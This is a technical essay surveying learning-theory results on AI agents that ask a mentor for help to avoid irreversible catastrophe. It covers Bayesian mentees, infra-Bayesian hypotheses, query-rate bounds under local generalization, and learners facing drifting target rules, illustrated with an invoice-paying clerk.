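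Corollaries 6 and 7 then no longer apply, because the merging lemma assumes that the truth has positive weight. The agent might keep asking the mentor forever, or settle on models that fitted the past and stop asking while the mentor still knows better. Plaut and colleagues' non-Bayesian agents have no prior weights, so this calculation does not apply to them.

The safety bound fails more gradually. To hold up to day t, its proof needs only a model that agrees with the real world until then. Each extra bit needed to describe that model halves w, so the designer must halve 1 − β to keep the same bound. Suppose the designer accepts a 1% chance of failure, the twin model takes ten bits more than the true one (so c_E is about 1/1,000), and 1 − β is one in a trillion. Even if the rest of the world needed no description at all, the bound would cover only 23 bits of tax rules and would lapse with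 the eighth rule, after eight months. To cover ten years, or about 120 rules, 1 − β would have to be about 10^108 times smaller than if the rules never changed. With β so close to 1, the set would contain almost every disaster that the clerk's models can describe, and the clerk would probably have to ask about nearly everything.

Cohen and Hutter suggest raising the weight of the truth by letting the mentor choose the first N actions, then using the resulting posterior as the new prior. This works well for what those N steps reveal, but it can't provide information that the world has not yet produced.

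A rule against unprecedented events also depends on what is recorded. Suppose a forger sends the company new bank details for an old supplier. A program can recognise "the first payment after a change of bank details", so the theorem covers that event. But if the forger takes over the supplier's existing account, no program could distinguish the next payment from the hundred before it using the clerk's records, so the theorem offers no protection.

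### A mentor who knows more than the record

The agent can cope with endless new bits if their odds follow a law. Suppose the authority picks each new code at random, and one of the clerk's models describes how the codes are drawn. That model is then true, and its weight stays positive. The clerk still gets most new codes wrong at first, but the model's probabilities are correct, so Corollaries 6 and 7 hold and the clerk's questions die away. The clerk in the first section knew the odds of a change but still had to ask every 23 days, and the results differ because of what the director knows in each case.

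Cohen and Hutter define a mentor's policy as a rule that assigns a probability to each action based on the history the mentor shares with the agent. Such a mentor cannot predict the lottery any better than the clerk can. But a director who receives the authority's circular each morning and does not pass it on falls outside this definition. The rest of this argument is an inference from Cohen and Hutter's definitions, not one of their theorems.

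Suppose the circular sets the code to A or B each morning by a coin toss. A right entry earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0.5, and the clerk learns the result the next day. The director always earns 1. Without asking, the clerk earns 0.75 on average, and experience cannot raise that. If asking reduces the reward by less than 0.25, the clerk does best to ask every day forever, despite knowing exactly how the code is chosen.

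Cohen and Hutter's agent could stop asking for help anyway. In the shared record, the director's choices look like coin tosses, so the best model of the mentor is one that tosses a coin. The agent would find that this policy is worth 0.75 on a typical day, no more than its own, and would see little reason to ask. Its query rate would decay, as in Corollary 7, while it earned 0.25 a day less than its mentor, contrary to Corollary 6.

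The record could also mislead the agent. Suppose the clerk always enters A when working alone. Every B on the record came from the director and was right. A world-model that uses the history and the action to predict rewards, but ignores who chose the action, would predict that B is always right. When the clerk started to enter B, B would be right only half the time.

The value of a private source depends on how quickly its information goes out of date. If there is a 1% chance each morning that the authority redraws the code, a clerk who knows yesterday's code is wrong today with probability 0.5% and loses 0.0025 on average. Asking every day is then worthwhile only if the loss from asking is smaller. Sending the circular to the clerk as well removes the problem, because the director's policy then depends only on shared information and the corollaries apply again. This agrees with Garber and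 colleagues' result that an AI that knows everything the human knows never needs to defer.

### Why the agent should not explore for itself

Cohen and colleagues prove that the possibility of change makes it dangerous for an agent to test its options itself instead of relying on a mentor. They consider agents that are *strongly asymptotically optimal*. In every world a computer could simulate, such an agent's value eventually approaches the best value available from its current situation. These worlds include ones whose rules can change at any time.

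Suppose that paying a known forger has lost money 99 times. A computer could simulate a world in which the first 99 payments lose money and the hundredth brings the greatest possible reward forever. That world looks exactly like the real one until the hundredth payment, so an agent that stops after 99 would not be optimal in it. The same argument applies however many payments have failed, so to be optimal in every such world, the agent must keep paying forgers forever. The proof assumes that the real world offers no course of action with rewards close to the maximum forever, because an agent that had found one could stop searching.

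The same holds for every course of action a program can describe, including dangerous ones. If one of them has a 1-in-1,000 chance of destroying the agent each time, the chance of surviving 10,000 attempts is about 1 in 20,000, and the agent will make infinitely many. The theorem is that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible. If the agent's destruction becomes inaccessible, Cohen and colleagues describe the agent as incapacitated, because an agent with normal abilities could always find some way to destroy itself.

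A Bayesian agent that simply maximises its expected reward can avoid this fate because it can give up on an uncertain action. In an example from the same paper, one action always earns 0.5. The other earns nothing before an unknown date and 1 from then on, and there is a 50% chance that the date never comes. Trying the uncertain action at the start raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. After a failed attempt at step 100, another attempt is worth at most 0.455, so the agent stops and stays safe, though it might miss a real improvement.

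Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. The more information Mentee expects to gain from watching the mentor, the more likely it is to ask. Its prior contains only a finite expected amount of information, so the rate at which it asks falls toward zero, and its performance at least matches the mentor's. If new tax rules added three bits of information every 30 days, the information would never run out, and this argument would no longer show that the rate falls toward zero.

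### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

An agent can also assume from the start that it cannot learn everything. Epstein and Schneider (2007), in *Learning Under Ambiguity*, imagine a player who bets on draws from a series of urns, each containing five balls that are black or white. A coin tossed once at the start sets the colour of one ball, the "coin ball", in every urn. Before each draw, a new administrator chooses the other four balls, including at least one black and at least one white, without knowing what earlier administrators chose. The player can hope to learn the coin ball's colour but has no reason to think that past administrators' choices will help predict the next one's.

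Epstein and Schneider's learner updates its probabilities for the coin ball, the fixed part of the world, by Bayes' rule under many theories of what past administrators did. It discards any theory under which the record is much less likely than under the best theory. For future administrators, the changing part, it keeps the whole range of possibilities, however many draws it has seen. Epstein and Schneider prove that, under mild conditions, the learner becomes certain about the fixed part while its uncertainty about the changing part never shrinks.

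Suppose that 60% of the balls drawn are black. The learner becomes certain that the coin ball is black. The next urn must then contain two, three or four black balls, so in the worst case a bet that pays £1 on black is worth 40p and one that pays £1 on white is worth 20p. A pessimistic player who can take 50p instead of betting does so every round, although betting on black would have earned 60p on average.

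Epstein and Schneider's model has no mentor, but it is easy to add one who can see inside each urn. With a black coin ball, at least three balls are always the same colour, so the mentor can find a bet worth at least 60p. Asking therefore gains the player at least 10p in every round, however long the game lasts. If a question costs less than 10p, it is best to ask in every round.

The learner's modesty protects it from a mistake that an ordinary Bayesian agent can make. If the truth is outside the Bayesian agent's models, its beliefs may never converge on the truth, but Epstein and Schneider point out that the agent still acts as if they will. However, the designer of their own learner decides in advance which parts of the world are learnable, so if the administrators secretly followed a pattern, the learner would never look for it. Heyen (2014), in *Learning under Ambiguity*, objects to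 discarding theories after the fact and shows that doing so can lead to choices that sharply contradict the ambiguity aversion the model is meant to capture.

*Infra-Bayesianism*, developed by Diffractor and the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy, extends this idea to agents that learn which parts of the world they can predict. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* argues that a realistic agent's models can never include the true world, because the real world is more complex than the agent and contains the agent itself. But the agent can still learn properties of the world, such as "every other bit is a 0", without any view about the remaining bits. Each hypothesis is therefore a set of possible worlds, and the agent judges a policy by how it does in the worst of them.

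Worst-case reasoning of this kind needs its own rule for updating beliefs. In an example from the same introduction, an agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". In one possible world, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the other, if the coin lands tails it earns 0.5 whatever it says, and if the coin lands heads it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The best plan made in advance is always to say "tails", which earns at least 0.5 on average in either world, while naming the side that came up guarantees an average of only 0.25. But once the coin has landed heads, each answer earns 0 in one of the worlds, so a simple worst-case comparison rates them equally. The infra-Bayesian rule avoids this tie by also keeping track of what the agent would have earned in each world if the coin had landed the other way.

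*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) applies this to repeated choice. A hypothesis assigns each action a set of possible distributions of outcomes. In each round, the outcome may come from any distribution in the chosen action's set, and which one may change over time and depend on the agent's past actions. For example, a robot might predict fairly well how objects move but have only a range of possibilities for how people will react to it. The agent's hypotheses need not describe the true world exactly, as long as the world stays within the limits that one of them sets.

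Regret here is how far the agent falls short of the best worst-case value under a true hypothesis. For a broad class of problems, the paper proves that regret over T rounds is of order √T, ignoring logarithms and constants. The bound needs no variation budget, however much the outcomes change, because the benchmark does not rise when they change in the agent's favour. The guarantee is therefore weaker than matching a mentor. In the urn game, a player who takes 50p every round has no regret, even if the mentor earns 60p.

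The method in that paper is too slow to run on large problems. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) give an efficient algorithm for a special case in which each hypothesis is a set of linear constraints on average outcomes. Its regret is also of order √T. They also prove that several slightly more general versions are NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm for them probably does not exist.

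These results do not yet replace a mentor. A simpler algorithm in the same paper, with regret of order T^(2/3), tries any action for which its current guess allows no outcome. Otherwise, it picks the action that looks best under a deliberately optimistic estimate of the worst case. This is reasonable when a bad choice affects only the present round, but dangerous when a single action can do permanent harm. Neither paper includes a mentor, so the bounds do not cover how often an agent would query one.

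Kosoy and Pathak also describe a difficulty that arises when two learners meet. Suppose Alice and Bob play a game, each assuming that the other's strategy belongs to a certain class. A strategy that does well against everything in the class may itself lie outside it. If both use such strategies, each is wrong about the other. The same can happen to a clerk and a forger who study each other's habits. The *grain of truth problem* is to find a natural, general class that contains its own best learner, and it remains open.

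## A help-seeking agent that keeps reaching new situations

A Bayesian agent needs hypotheses about how the world works, and its guarantees no longer apply if none of them is true. Plaut and colleagues designed an agent that learns what the mentor would do instead of predicting the world. It also checks how far each new situation is from those it has already asked about. The mentor's rules never change, but the agent may keep meeting situations unlike any before. How often it must ask depends on how complicated the mentor's rules are and how quickly the range of situations grows.

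### Counting survival instead of reward

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, an action's payoff is the probability that it causes no catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. A catastrophe is any irreversible harm. The product of the payoffs over a run is the probability of avoiding catastrophe throughout the run, and the agent tries to make this product nearly as large as the mentor's.

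An agent can have a low average risk and still be almost certain not to survive a long run, because its chance of surviving is the product of its chances of surviving each step. Suppose its risk at step t is 0.01/√t, so that it becomes steadily safer. Over a million steps its average risk is only 1 in 50,000, and it does well by the usual standard of sublinear regret. But the risks add up to about 20, so its chance of surviving the run is about e⁻²⁰, or two in a billion.

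Regret here is the logarithm of the mentor's chance of survival minus the logarithm of the agent's, so a regret of 0.05 means that the agent is about 95% as likely as the mentor to survive. The total must tend to zero as the length of the run, T, grows, which is called *subconstant* regret. The agent knows T and is more cautious from the start when T is larger, so the total can be smaller for longer runs. It can't be expected to shrink during a run, because risks already taken still count.

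The agent never sees its payoffs. For example, a clerk who pays a strange invoice without causing any harm does not find out whether the risk was 1% or 30%. All feedback therefore comes from the mentor. The mentor may be imperfect, but Plaut and colleagues argue that perhaps nobody should build an application that has no mentor who is almost always safe.

### Local generalization

For old answers to be useful, they must be a guide to similar situations. Let x be a list of n numbers that describes a situation, π(x) the mentor's action there, and μ_t(x, y) the payoff of action y in situation x at step t. *Local generalization* is the assumption that, for some constant L and every pair of situations x and x′,

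|μ_t(x, π(x)) − μ_t(x, π(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖.

The left side is the difference in safety between doing what the mentor would do here and copying what the mentor did in x′. The assumption limits that difference to L times the distance between the two situations. Suppose invoices differ only in their amount and L is 0.00001 per pound. If the director approved an invoice for £900, paying one for £950 is at most 0.05 percentage points riskier than whatever the director would do with it.

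The mentor may still treat similar situations differently. If the director approves a £999 payment but holds a £1,001 payment, the assumption requires paying and holding to be almost equally safe near £1,000.

Whether the assumption holds depends on how situations are described in numbers. Plaut and colleagues use the example of a spot on an X-ray. If it is safe to ignore a 3 mm spot, it is probably safe to ignore a 3.1 mm spot of the same density in the same place. If the risk jumps at 3 mm, size alone is a bad description, and a better one would place the two spots far apart. The agent does not need L or the description itself, only the distance from a new situation to the nearest one on record, in some space where the assumption holds. Plaut and colleagues prove that without local generalization, no agent can avoid catastrophe with few questions, even when the mentor's rules are simple.

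### How the agent decides whether to ask

At each step, a learning algorithm trained on the mentor's past answers proposes an action. The agent looks up the nearest recorded situation in which the mentor chose that action. If that situation is farther away than a threshold ε, the agent asks the mentor, takes the mentor's action, and adds the answer to the record. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. It also asks at about k randomly chosen steps during the run, to keep training the algorithm.

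Suppose ε is £100, and the clerk's record shows that the director approved an invoice for £900 and held one for £1,400. An invoice for £950 arrives and the learner proposes paying it. The nearest approved invoice is £50 away, so the clerk pays. The learner also proposes paying an invoice for £1,350. The nearest approved invoice is £450 away, so the clerk asks the director. The £1,400 invoice is only £50 away, but the director held it, which is a reason to hold the new one too.

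When the learner is right, the agent does what the mentor would have done, so it adds risk only when it follows one of the learner's mistakes. Local generalization limits the extra risk to Lε each time, so the total is at most Lε times the number of mistakes the learner makes. If the agent uses logarithms, this bound must also be divided by the smallest possible payoff.

It may seem that the situations that make the agent ask must all be more than ε apart, but they need not be. Suppose the director holds the £1,350 invoice, and one for £1,340 arrives next. If the learner still proposes paying, the nearest approval is still £900, and the clerk asks again. This can happen only when the learner is wrong, however, and there are few such steps. The other questions about each action do lie more than ε apart, and a limited space has room for only so many of them. If diam(s) is the greatest distance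 between any two situations the agent has met, there can be about (diam(s)/ε)ⁿ of them for each action. The number of questions is therefore at most of the order of

k + R + A × diam(s)ⁿ/εⁿ,

where R is the number of mistakes and A the number of actions. This is the query bound in Theorem 5 of *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, in which Plaut and colleagues give the algorithm in this form.

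### Why no agent can manage with every mentor

The method works only if the learner makes few mistakes. Theorem 4.1 of the earlier paper proves that no method can succeed with every mentor. In the proof, situations are random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and there are two actions. The range is divided into f equal sections, and a coin toss decides which action is right in each. The right action is perfectly safe. The wrong one is safe at the edges of the section and riskiest in the middle, where the risk reaches L/(2f), the most that local generalization allows. Because both actions are safe at the edges, the right action can change from one section to the next, so an answer about one section gives no information about any other.

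In an example with a million steps, L = 1 and 10,000 sections, about 100 situations fall in each section. The wrong action has a risk of 1 in 20,000 in the middle of a section and 1 in 40,000 on average. If the agent asks 1,000 questions, it can learn the right action in at most 1,000 sections. The other 9,000 contain about 900,000 situations, where the agent has to guess and is wrong about 450,000 times. The risks add up to 450,000/40,000 = 11.25, so the agent's chance of survival is about e^(−11.25), or 0.000013, while the mentor is certain to survive.

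An agent that knew where the sections were could also survive with certainty by asking one question in each, or 10,000 in all. But the number of sections, f, can increase with T. The proof sets f to about √(QT), where Q is the expected number of questions. If Q is sublinear, f grows faster than Q, so the agent asks no questions in most sections, but more slowly than T, so the sections stay wide enough for the risk of wrong guesses to add up. The worst-case regret is at least of order L√(T/(Q + 1)), which grows without limit. Even with a mentor who never causes a catastrophe, the worst-case chance of survival tends to zero for any agent whose query rate tends to zero.

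Taking the same arithmetic slightly further than the paper does shows roughly how much safety a constant query rate can provide. Suppose the agent asks for help at a fraction q of all steps and the world has twice as many sections as the agent has questions. The total risk is then about L/(32q), whatever the length of the run. With L = 1, the agent has about a 73% chance of survival if it asks at 10% of steps and about a 4% chance if it asks at 1%.

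This is a small-scale form of open-endedness. The payoffs never change, and situations come from the same distribution at every step, but describing the mentor's policy takes one bit for each section. That is 10,000 bits in the million-step example, and more in longer runs. The Bayesian agent had a similar problem with the endless tax rules, but Theorem 4.1 uses a separate world for each run length, with more sections in the worlds for longer runs. In any one of these worlds, the agent would eventually run out of sections to ask about.

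The construction can be adapted to a single world that never runs out of new situations. Suppose sections of width 0.1 lie end to end along an endless line, L is 1, and the situations move on to the next section every 100 steps. The wrong action has an average risk of 2.5% per step, so an agent that takes it throughout a section has about an 8% chance of surviving that section. An agent that guesses instead of asking has about a 54% chance of surviving each section. An agent must therefore ask in nearly every section to have a lasting chance of survival, so its query rate levels off at about 1%.

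### How much novelty a learner can cope with

Learning theorists have found a similar limit for learners with no mentor and nothing catastrophic to avoid. Their learner guesses the answer in each new situation and then always sees the correct one. The penalty for a wrong guess is bounded, and the learner succeeds if its average loss tends to zero whatever fixed rule determines the answers. Success requires that, however one divides the space of situations into countably many regions, the number of regions visited in T steps grows more slowly than T. *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible* (2017) proves that this condition is necessary and sufficient when the sequence of situations is fixed in advance. Steve Hanneke offered $1,000 for settling whether it is sufficient in general, and *Universal Online Learning* (Blanchard, 2022) proves that it is.

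Situations drawn at random from one fixed distribution meet the condition even if none recurs exactly, because a limited number of regions soon contains nearly all of them. The endless line does not meet it, because one step in every hundred reaches a new region.

The situations in Theorem 4.1 also meet the condition, so a learner that saw every answer could bring its average loss to zero on any one of those worlds. The help-seeking agent's task is harder because its total loss must go to zero, it sees an answer only when it asks, and the world may be more finely divided in a longer run.

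The larger the possible penalty for a single mistake, the less novelty a learner can handle. If the penalty has no upper limit, the learner can succeed only if it visits a finite number of regions. The argument for this in *Universal Online Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) resembles the sections construction. Each region's answer is chosen at random, so earlier answers don't help on the first visit to a region, and the penalties grow quickly from one region to the next.

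Blanchard also found that the simplest way to reuse old answers, copying the nearest one, can fail. A few misleading answers can remain the nearest to new situations indefinitely and cause an unlimited number of mistakes. Discarding each answer after two uses restores the guarantee. Plaut and colleagues' agent can reuse an answer any number of times, but only in situations within a limited distance of the original one.

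### What is possible with a simpler mentor

The positive theorems assume that the agent knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and that this class is not too rich. The *VC dimension* of a class is the largest number of situations for which every combination of answers is given by some policy in the class. For example, the class of rules that approve every invoice below a certain amount and hold the rest has VC dimension 1, because no such rule approves a larger invoice and holds a smaller one. In the sections construction, the VC dimension is the number of sections, which grows without bound as T increases.

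The *Littlestone dimension* is the largest number of mistakes that an opponent who chooses the situations can force on the best possible learner. It is infinite for the cut-off rules if amounts can be any real number, because the opponent can keep choosing an amount between the largest approved invoice and the smallest held one and announcing that the learner's guess was wrong.

The theorems therefore require either that the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, or that it has a finite VC dimension and the situations are *σ-smooth*. Situations are σ-smooth if no set of them is ever more than 1/σ times as likely as it is under some fixed baseline distribution. For example, if the baseline is uniform between £0 and £10,000 and σ is 0.1, an opponent can give any £10 band a probability of at most 1%, so it can't concentrate its choices around the cut-off. In the results, d is the Littlestone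 dimension in the first case and the VC dimension in the second.

Under either condition, regret and the query rate both tend to zero. In the first paper, regret is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)), ignoring logarithms, and the number of questions is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). The later paper sets k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) and ε = T^(−1/(n+1)). The agent then asks fewer questions, but its regret is of order T^(−1/(2n+2)), a slightly weaker safety guarantee. The table shows the query rates, with all constants set to 1 and the spread of situations held fixed.

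| Numbers describing a situation, n | Exponent of T, first paper | Exponent of T, later paper | Query rate over a million steps, later paper | Steps needed for a 1% rate, later paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

The guarantee holds, but when each situation is described by ten numbers, the decay would take longer than any agent will run. Most of the questions in the bound come from random sampling. With one number per situation and a million steps, the agent asks about 32,000 questions at random and about 1,000 because a situation is unfamiliar. The two kinds of questions are connected, because covering the space with questions limits how small ε can be, and a larger ε means the learner can make fewer mistakes.

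### When the range of situations keeps growing

Plaut and colleagues allow an unlimited space of situations, but the number of questions the agent asks depends on diam(s)ⁿ, which is, up to a constant, the volume of a ball containing everything the agent has encountered. This volume grows if the company keeps expanding into countries where invoices look different.

If diam(s) grows as T^a, this territory grows as T^(an). The later paper's final bound multiplies the territory by T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), so the bound is sublinear only if a is less than 1/(n(2n+2)). When each situation is described by two numbers (n = 2), diam(s) must grow more slowly than T^(1/12).

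Part of this restriction comes from simplifying the formula. The more detailed bound in Theorem 5, given earlier, multiplies the territory only by 1/εⁿ, which is T^(n/(n+1)). The same algorithm with the same settings therefore asks a sublinear number of questions whenever a is less than 1/(n(n+1)).

Other choices of k and ε allow still faster growth. The following calculation applies Theorem 5 but is not in either paper. Suppose the mentor's class has a fixed, finite Littlestone dimension d. Let k = T/log T and ε = 1/(log T)³.

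- The learner's mistakes are at most of order (T/k) × d log k, which is no more than d(log T)².
- Regret is at most Lε times the number of mistakes, or about Ld/log T. This tends to zero.
- The number of questions is at most of order T/log T + d(log T)² + A × T^(an) × (log T)^(3n).

The first two terms of the last line are sublinear, and the third is sublinear exactly when a is less than 1/n. The agent can therefore keep both promises under that condition. New territory must grow more slowly than time, in the sense that it may grow as T raised to any power less than 1.

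| Numbers describing a situation, n | Limit on a, final bound | Limit on a, Theorem 5 with the same settings | Limit on a, retuned settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/12 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/24 | 1/12 | 1/3 |

The retuned settings matter more for the long-run limit than for practice. Regret falls only as 1/log T, which is 7% at a million steps and nearly 4% at a trillion. When two numbers describe each situation, (log T)⁶ is about 7 million at a million steps, so the agent could ask for help at every step without exceeding the bound.

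The calculation also assumes that the mentor's rules stay equally simple as the territory grows. If every new region has its own answers, d grows in proportion to the territory. ε must then shrink by the same factor to keep regret low, and the limit on a falls back to 1/(n(n+1)). When one number describes each situation, this means the territory must grow more slowly than √T.

In the smooth case, the retuned result holds if σ stays fixed, but σ may shrink as the territory grows. For example, if the baseline is spread evenly over the territory and the latest situations all fall in one small part of it, σ shrinks in inverse proportion to the territory's size. The limit on a is then 1/(n(n+1)) here too.

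These limits come from upper bounds, so a better agent might need fewer questions. Suppose the clerk knows that the director uses a cut-off and has seen the director hold an invoice for £1,400. An invoice for £50,000 is far outside the familiar range, but every cut-off that fits the record would require holding it. Plaut and colleagues' agent asks anyway, because no recorded hold is within ε of the new invoice. Asking gives it some protection if its learner is wrong.

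The spread can also exaggerate how much is new. A single invoice for £10 million greatly increases diam(s) but adds only one situation. The proof uses the number of situations that lie more than ε apart, so a few distant outliers lead to only a few more questions.

### What may change and what may not

The payoffs may vary from step to step and depend on what has happened so far. The agent never sees them, so they can't affect its behaviour, and one run satisfies the bounds for every sequence of payoffs that obeys local generalization. The clerk's guarantee therefore still holds if forgery becomes more or less common, as long as the payoffs still obey local generalization.

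That proviso is stricter than it looks. Suppose the director approves invoices below £1,000 and holds the rest. Forgers then start to send invoices for about £1,000, so paying at that amount becomes far more dangerous than holding. The director's policy and the distance between £999 and £1,001 have not changed, but a clerk who pays £1,001 because the director approved £999 now takes a large risk that the director would not have taken, so local generalization fails. In general, payoffs may change only if the mentor's two answers stay almost equally safe wherever the mentor switches between them.

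The mentor's policy must stay fixed, since old answers are no guide to a policy the mentor has abandoned. The measure of distance and L must also stay fixed. If two kinds of invoice that used to be alike come to differ in risk, the clerk's record will make the second kind look familiar when it isn't.

### From survival to reward

The later paper extends the guarantee to *Markov decision processes*, in which the agent's action affects which situation comes next. One bad step can permanently shut the agent out of good situations, as in the "Heaven or Hell" problem. Local generalization now applies to the probabilities of the next situation instead of the chance of catastrophe, and the rewards do not have to satisfy it.

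The agent is unchanged. The survival bound holds for every admissible sequence of payoffs at once, so for the proof Plaut and colleagues set the payoff at each step to the probability that the next situation falls in a particular set. If the survival regret is at most r for every such choice, then at every step the agent's probability of being in any given set of situations is at most r below the mentor's. Over T steps, the agent therefore loses at most rT in reward by being in worse situations, plus at most one unit for each mistake. Because r tends to zero as T grows, the total loss is sublinear.

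With the later paper's settings, the total loss is of order L × T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) × d log T when the Littlestone dimension is finite. If one number describes each situation and all constants are 1, r is about 0.44 for a run of a million steps and 0.03 for a run of a trillion. The bound on the number of questions is the same as before.

Two earlier guarantees of this kind, by Maillard and colleagues and by Kosoy, assumed a finite number of situations, so an agent could eventually ask about all of them. Ebtekar and Cohen avoid the dependence on n by assuming that the true environment is among their agent's hypotheses. Their agent hands control to a mentor on about T^(2/3) log T steps for exploration and on only a constant number of steps for safety.

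### The limits the authors acknowledge

Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm is not ready for practical use. When many numbers are needed to describe each situation, the bounds on regret and on the number of questions are only barely sublinear. Safety may not be the main reason the bounds are this weak, since Ortner and Ryabko obtained the same exponent for regret in 2012 for an agent that can recover from any error. Plaut and colleagues suggest giving the agent a set of past examples to start from, because at present it learns only by asking.

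Computation is another obstacle. In the smooth case, the later paper's learner keeps a weight for each policy in a finite approximation to the mentor's class. Over T steps, that approximation may contain as many as (41T)^d policies. For a million steps, this limit is 41 million if d is 1 and about 10⁷⁶ if d is 10. The agent must also know the class in advance and see each situation in full. The first paper leaves open whether a finite VC dimension is enough when an opponent can choose situations freely.

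The most demanding requirement is an exact measure of distance. The paper compares it to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built, and says it is unknown whether standard detectors measure distance in a space where local generalization holds. When a single number describes each situation (d = 1), the bound allows the learner about 440 mistakes in a million steps, ignoring constants. Only the distance test limits the harm from those mistakes. If a detector wrongly classified the situation as familiar in 1% of those cases, the agent would make about four mistakes with no limit on the harm they could do.

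## A mentor whose answers or skill change

Plaut and colleagues' guarantee requires the mentor's policy to stay fixed, but real mentors can change in two ways. The finance director may adopt a new rule, which changes both the right answers and the director's answers. Or the right answers may stay the same while the director, through tiredness or haste, gets worse at finding them. If the director starts approving invoices that used to be held, the clerk should copy the new answers in the first case and rely on them less in the second. A clerk who sees only the director's answers can't tell which has happened. Learning theorists have worked out how a learner should follow a changing rule. Work on experts whose skill varies is newer and mostly experimental.

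### A correct rule that drifts

*Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (Hanneke, Kanade and Yang, 2015) builds on a model that Helmbold and Long studied in the early 1990s. Situations arrive one at a time, drawn independently from a fixed distribution. A rule from a known class of VC dimension d gives the right answer to each. The rule may change between steps, but only on a limited share Δ_t of situations. At each step, the learner predicts the answer, then sees the right one.

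Suppose invoices are spread evenly between £0 and £10,000, and the director approves those below a cut-off. The class of cut-off rules has d = 1. If Δ is one in a million at every step, the cut-off can move up or down by a penny per invoice.

The clerk has to decide how many past answers to trust. With few answers, the clerk knows the cut-off only roughly. With many, most of them describe a cut-off that has since moved. If the clerk fits a rule to the last m answers, the chance of a mistake is at most of the order of

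mΔ/2 + d/m,

leaving out constants and a logarithm. The first term is the average drift since those answers arrived, and the second is the error from having only m of them. With Δ at one in a million, the sum is about 1% for m = 100, 0.14% for m = 1,400 and 5% for m = 100,000. The best window is about √(2d/Δ) answers long, which gives an error of about √(2dΔ). If the drift quadruples, the best window halves and the error doubles.

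The square root appears because few invoices fall near the cut-off. Among 1,000 invoices, neighbouring amounts are about £10 apart, so the clerk can place the cut-off only to within about £10. While those 1,000 invoices arrive, the cut-off can move £10. Using fewer invoices would make the clerk's estimate less precise, and using more would give the cut-off time to move further.

No method can do much better in general. Hanneke and colleagues report a lower bound by Helmbold and Long for rules with n cut-offs, one in each of n sections of the range. For any learner, some drifting sequence of these rules keeps the learner's error above about 0.14 × √(nΔ). The same bound holds for richer classes that contain such rules, including the class of rules that divide a space with a flat boundary.

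The formula needs Δ, which the clerk is unlikely to know. Hanneke and colleagues describe a learner that doesn't need it. The learner keeps extending the stretch of past answers it considers while some single rule still explains them with only a few exceptions, and then uses the rule that fits best. The number of exceptions it allows grows with d and with the logarithm of the stretch's length. Its error is of the same order as if it had known the drift in advance, even if the drift speeds up and slows down.

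### When the mistakes die away

In a fixed world, the learner's error falls roughly as d/t, so its mistakes keep getting rarer. For rules that cut a circle into two equal halves, Theorem 2 of the same paper shows that a learner in a drifting world can guarantee a sublinear number of mistakes if and only if the total drift, Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_T, is sublinear.

The "if" half follows from the trade-off above. Suppose the learner uses a fixed window of M answers. Its error at any step is at most on the order of the drift within the window plus d log(M/d)/M. Each step's drift falls inside at most M windows, so over the whole run the drift term adds up to at most M times the total drift. If the total drift is sublinear, this adds nothing to the long-run average, leaving only d log(M/d)/M, which a larger M makes arbitrarily small.

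The "only if" half follows from considering an opponent who tosses a coin at every step and rotates the dividing line one way or the other, far enough to change the answer on a share Δ_t of the circle. The learner has to predict before it has any evidence of the toss. The two possible new rules disagree on a share 2Δ_t of situations, where the learner is wrong half the time. It therefore makes a mistake with probability at least Δ_t, up to a limit of one half, and the expected mistakes add up at least as fast as the drift. Hanneke and colleagues note that the argument extends easily to many other classes.

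The theorem also covers sudden switches, where Δ_t = 1. If each new director rewrites the rules and each term is longer than the last by a fixed amount, the number of rewrites grows like √T and the clerk's average error can tend to zero. If every director serves four years, no clerk can guarantee that their average error will tend to zero.

The learner in Theorem 2 sees the right answer at every step, so it has unlimited information about the past, but its errors still level off. A help-seeking agent, by contrast, asks before it acts, so a question about an invoice prevents a mistake on that invoice.

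### How many questions the drift requires

Hanneke and colleagues also study a learner that sees the right answer only when it requests it, which it may do after each prediction. Theorem 3 covers rules that divide a space of d dimensions with a flat boundary through the centre, with situations spread evenly in all directions. The learner works in batches of about √(d/Δ) steps, and in each one it learns the rule afresh. It first requests every answer until it has a rough boundary. After that it requests answers only for situations close to its current boundary, where the remaining doubt lies, and each round of such requests halves its error. The error stays at the order of √(dΔ), and the expected number of requests over T steps is at most of the order of

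√(dΔ) × log^(3/2)(1/(dΔ)) × T.

The request rate levels off above zero: with d = 4, a drift Δ of one in a million and every constant set to 1, the learner asks for help at about 9% of steps indefinitely. Quadrupling the drift doubles the main term, but the logarithm offsets part of the increase, so the rate in this example rises to about 15%. The scaling is more trustworthy than these percentages, because the constants in the proof are far larger than 1. As the proof is written, the first stage of every batch takes about 590 million requests per dimension, and with d = 4 the result is uninformative unless Δ is below about one in a hundred billion.

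Theorem 3 gives an upper bound, so it leaves open whether a cleverer learner could stop asking. A simple argument, not in the paper, shows that it could not. Suppose the clerk has just learned the exact cut-off, which will then either rise steadily by a penny per invoice or fall steadily by a penny per invoice. The invoices look the same in both cases. After n invoices without a question, the two possible rules disagree on a share 2nΔ of invoices, so whichever rule the clerk follows is wrong on a share of at least nΔ in one of the two cases. To keep the error at or below e, the clerk must ask at least once every e/Δ invoices. If e is 1% and Δ is one in a million, that is once every 10,000 invoices, during which the cut-off moves £100.

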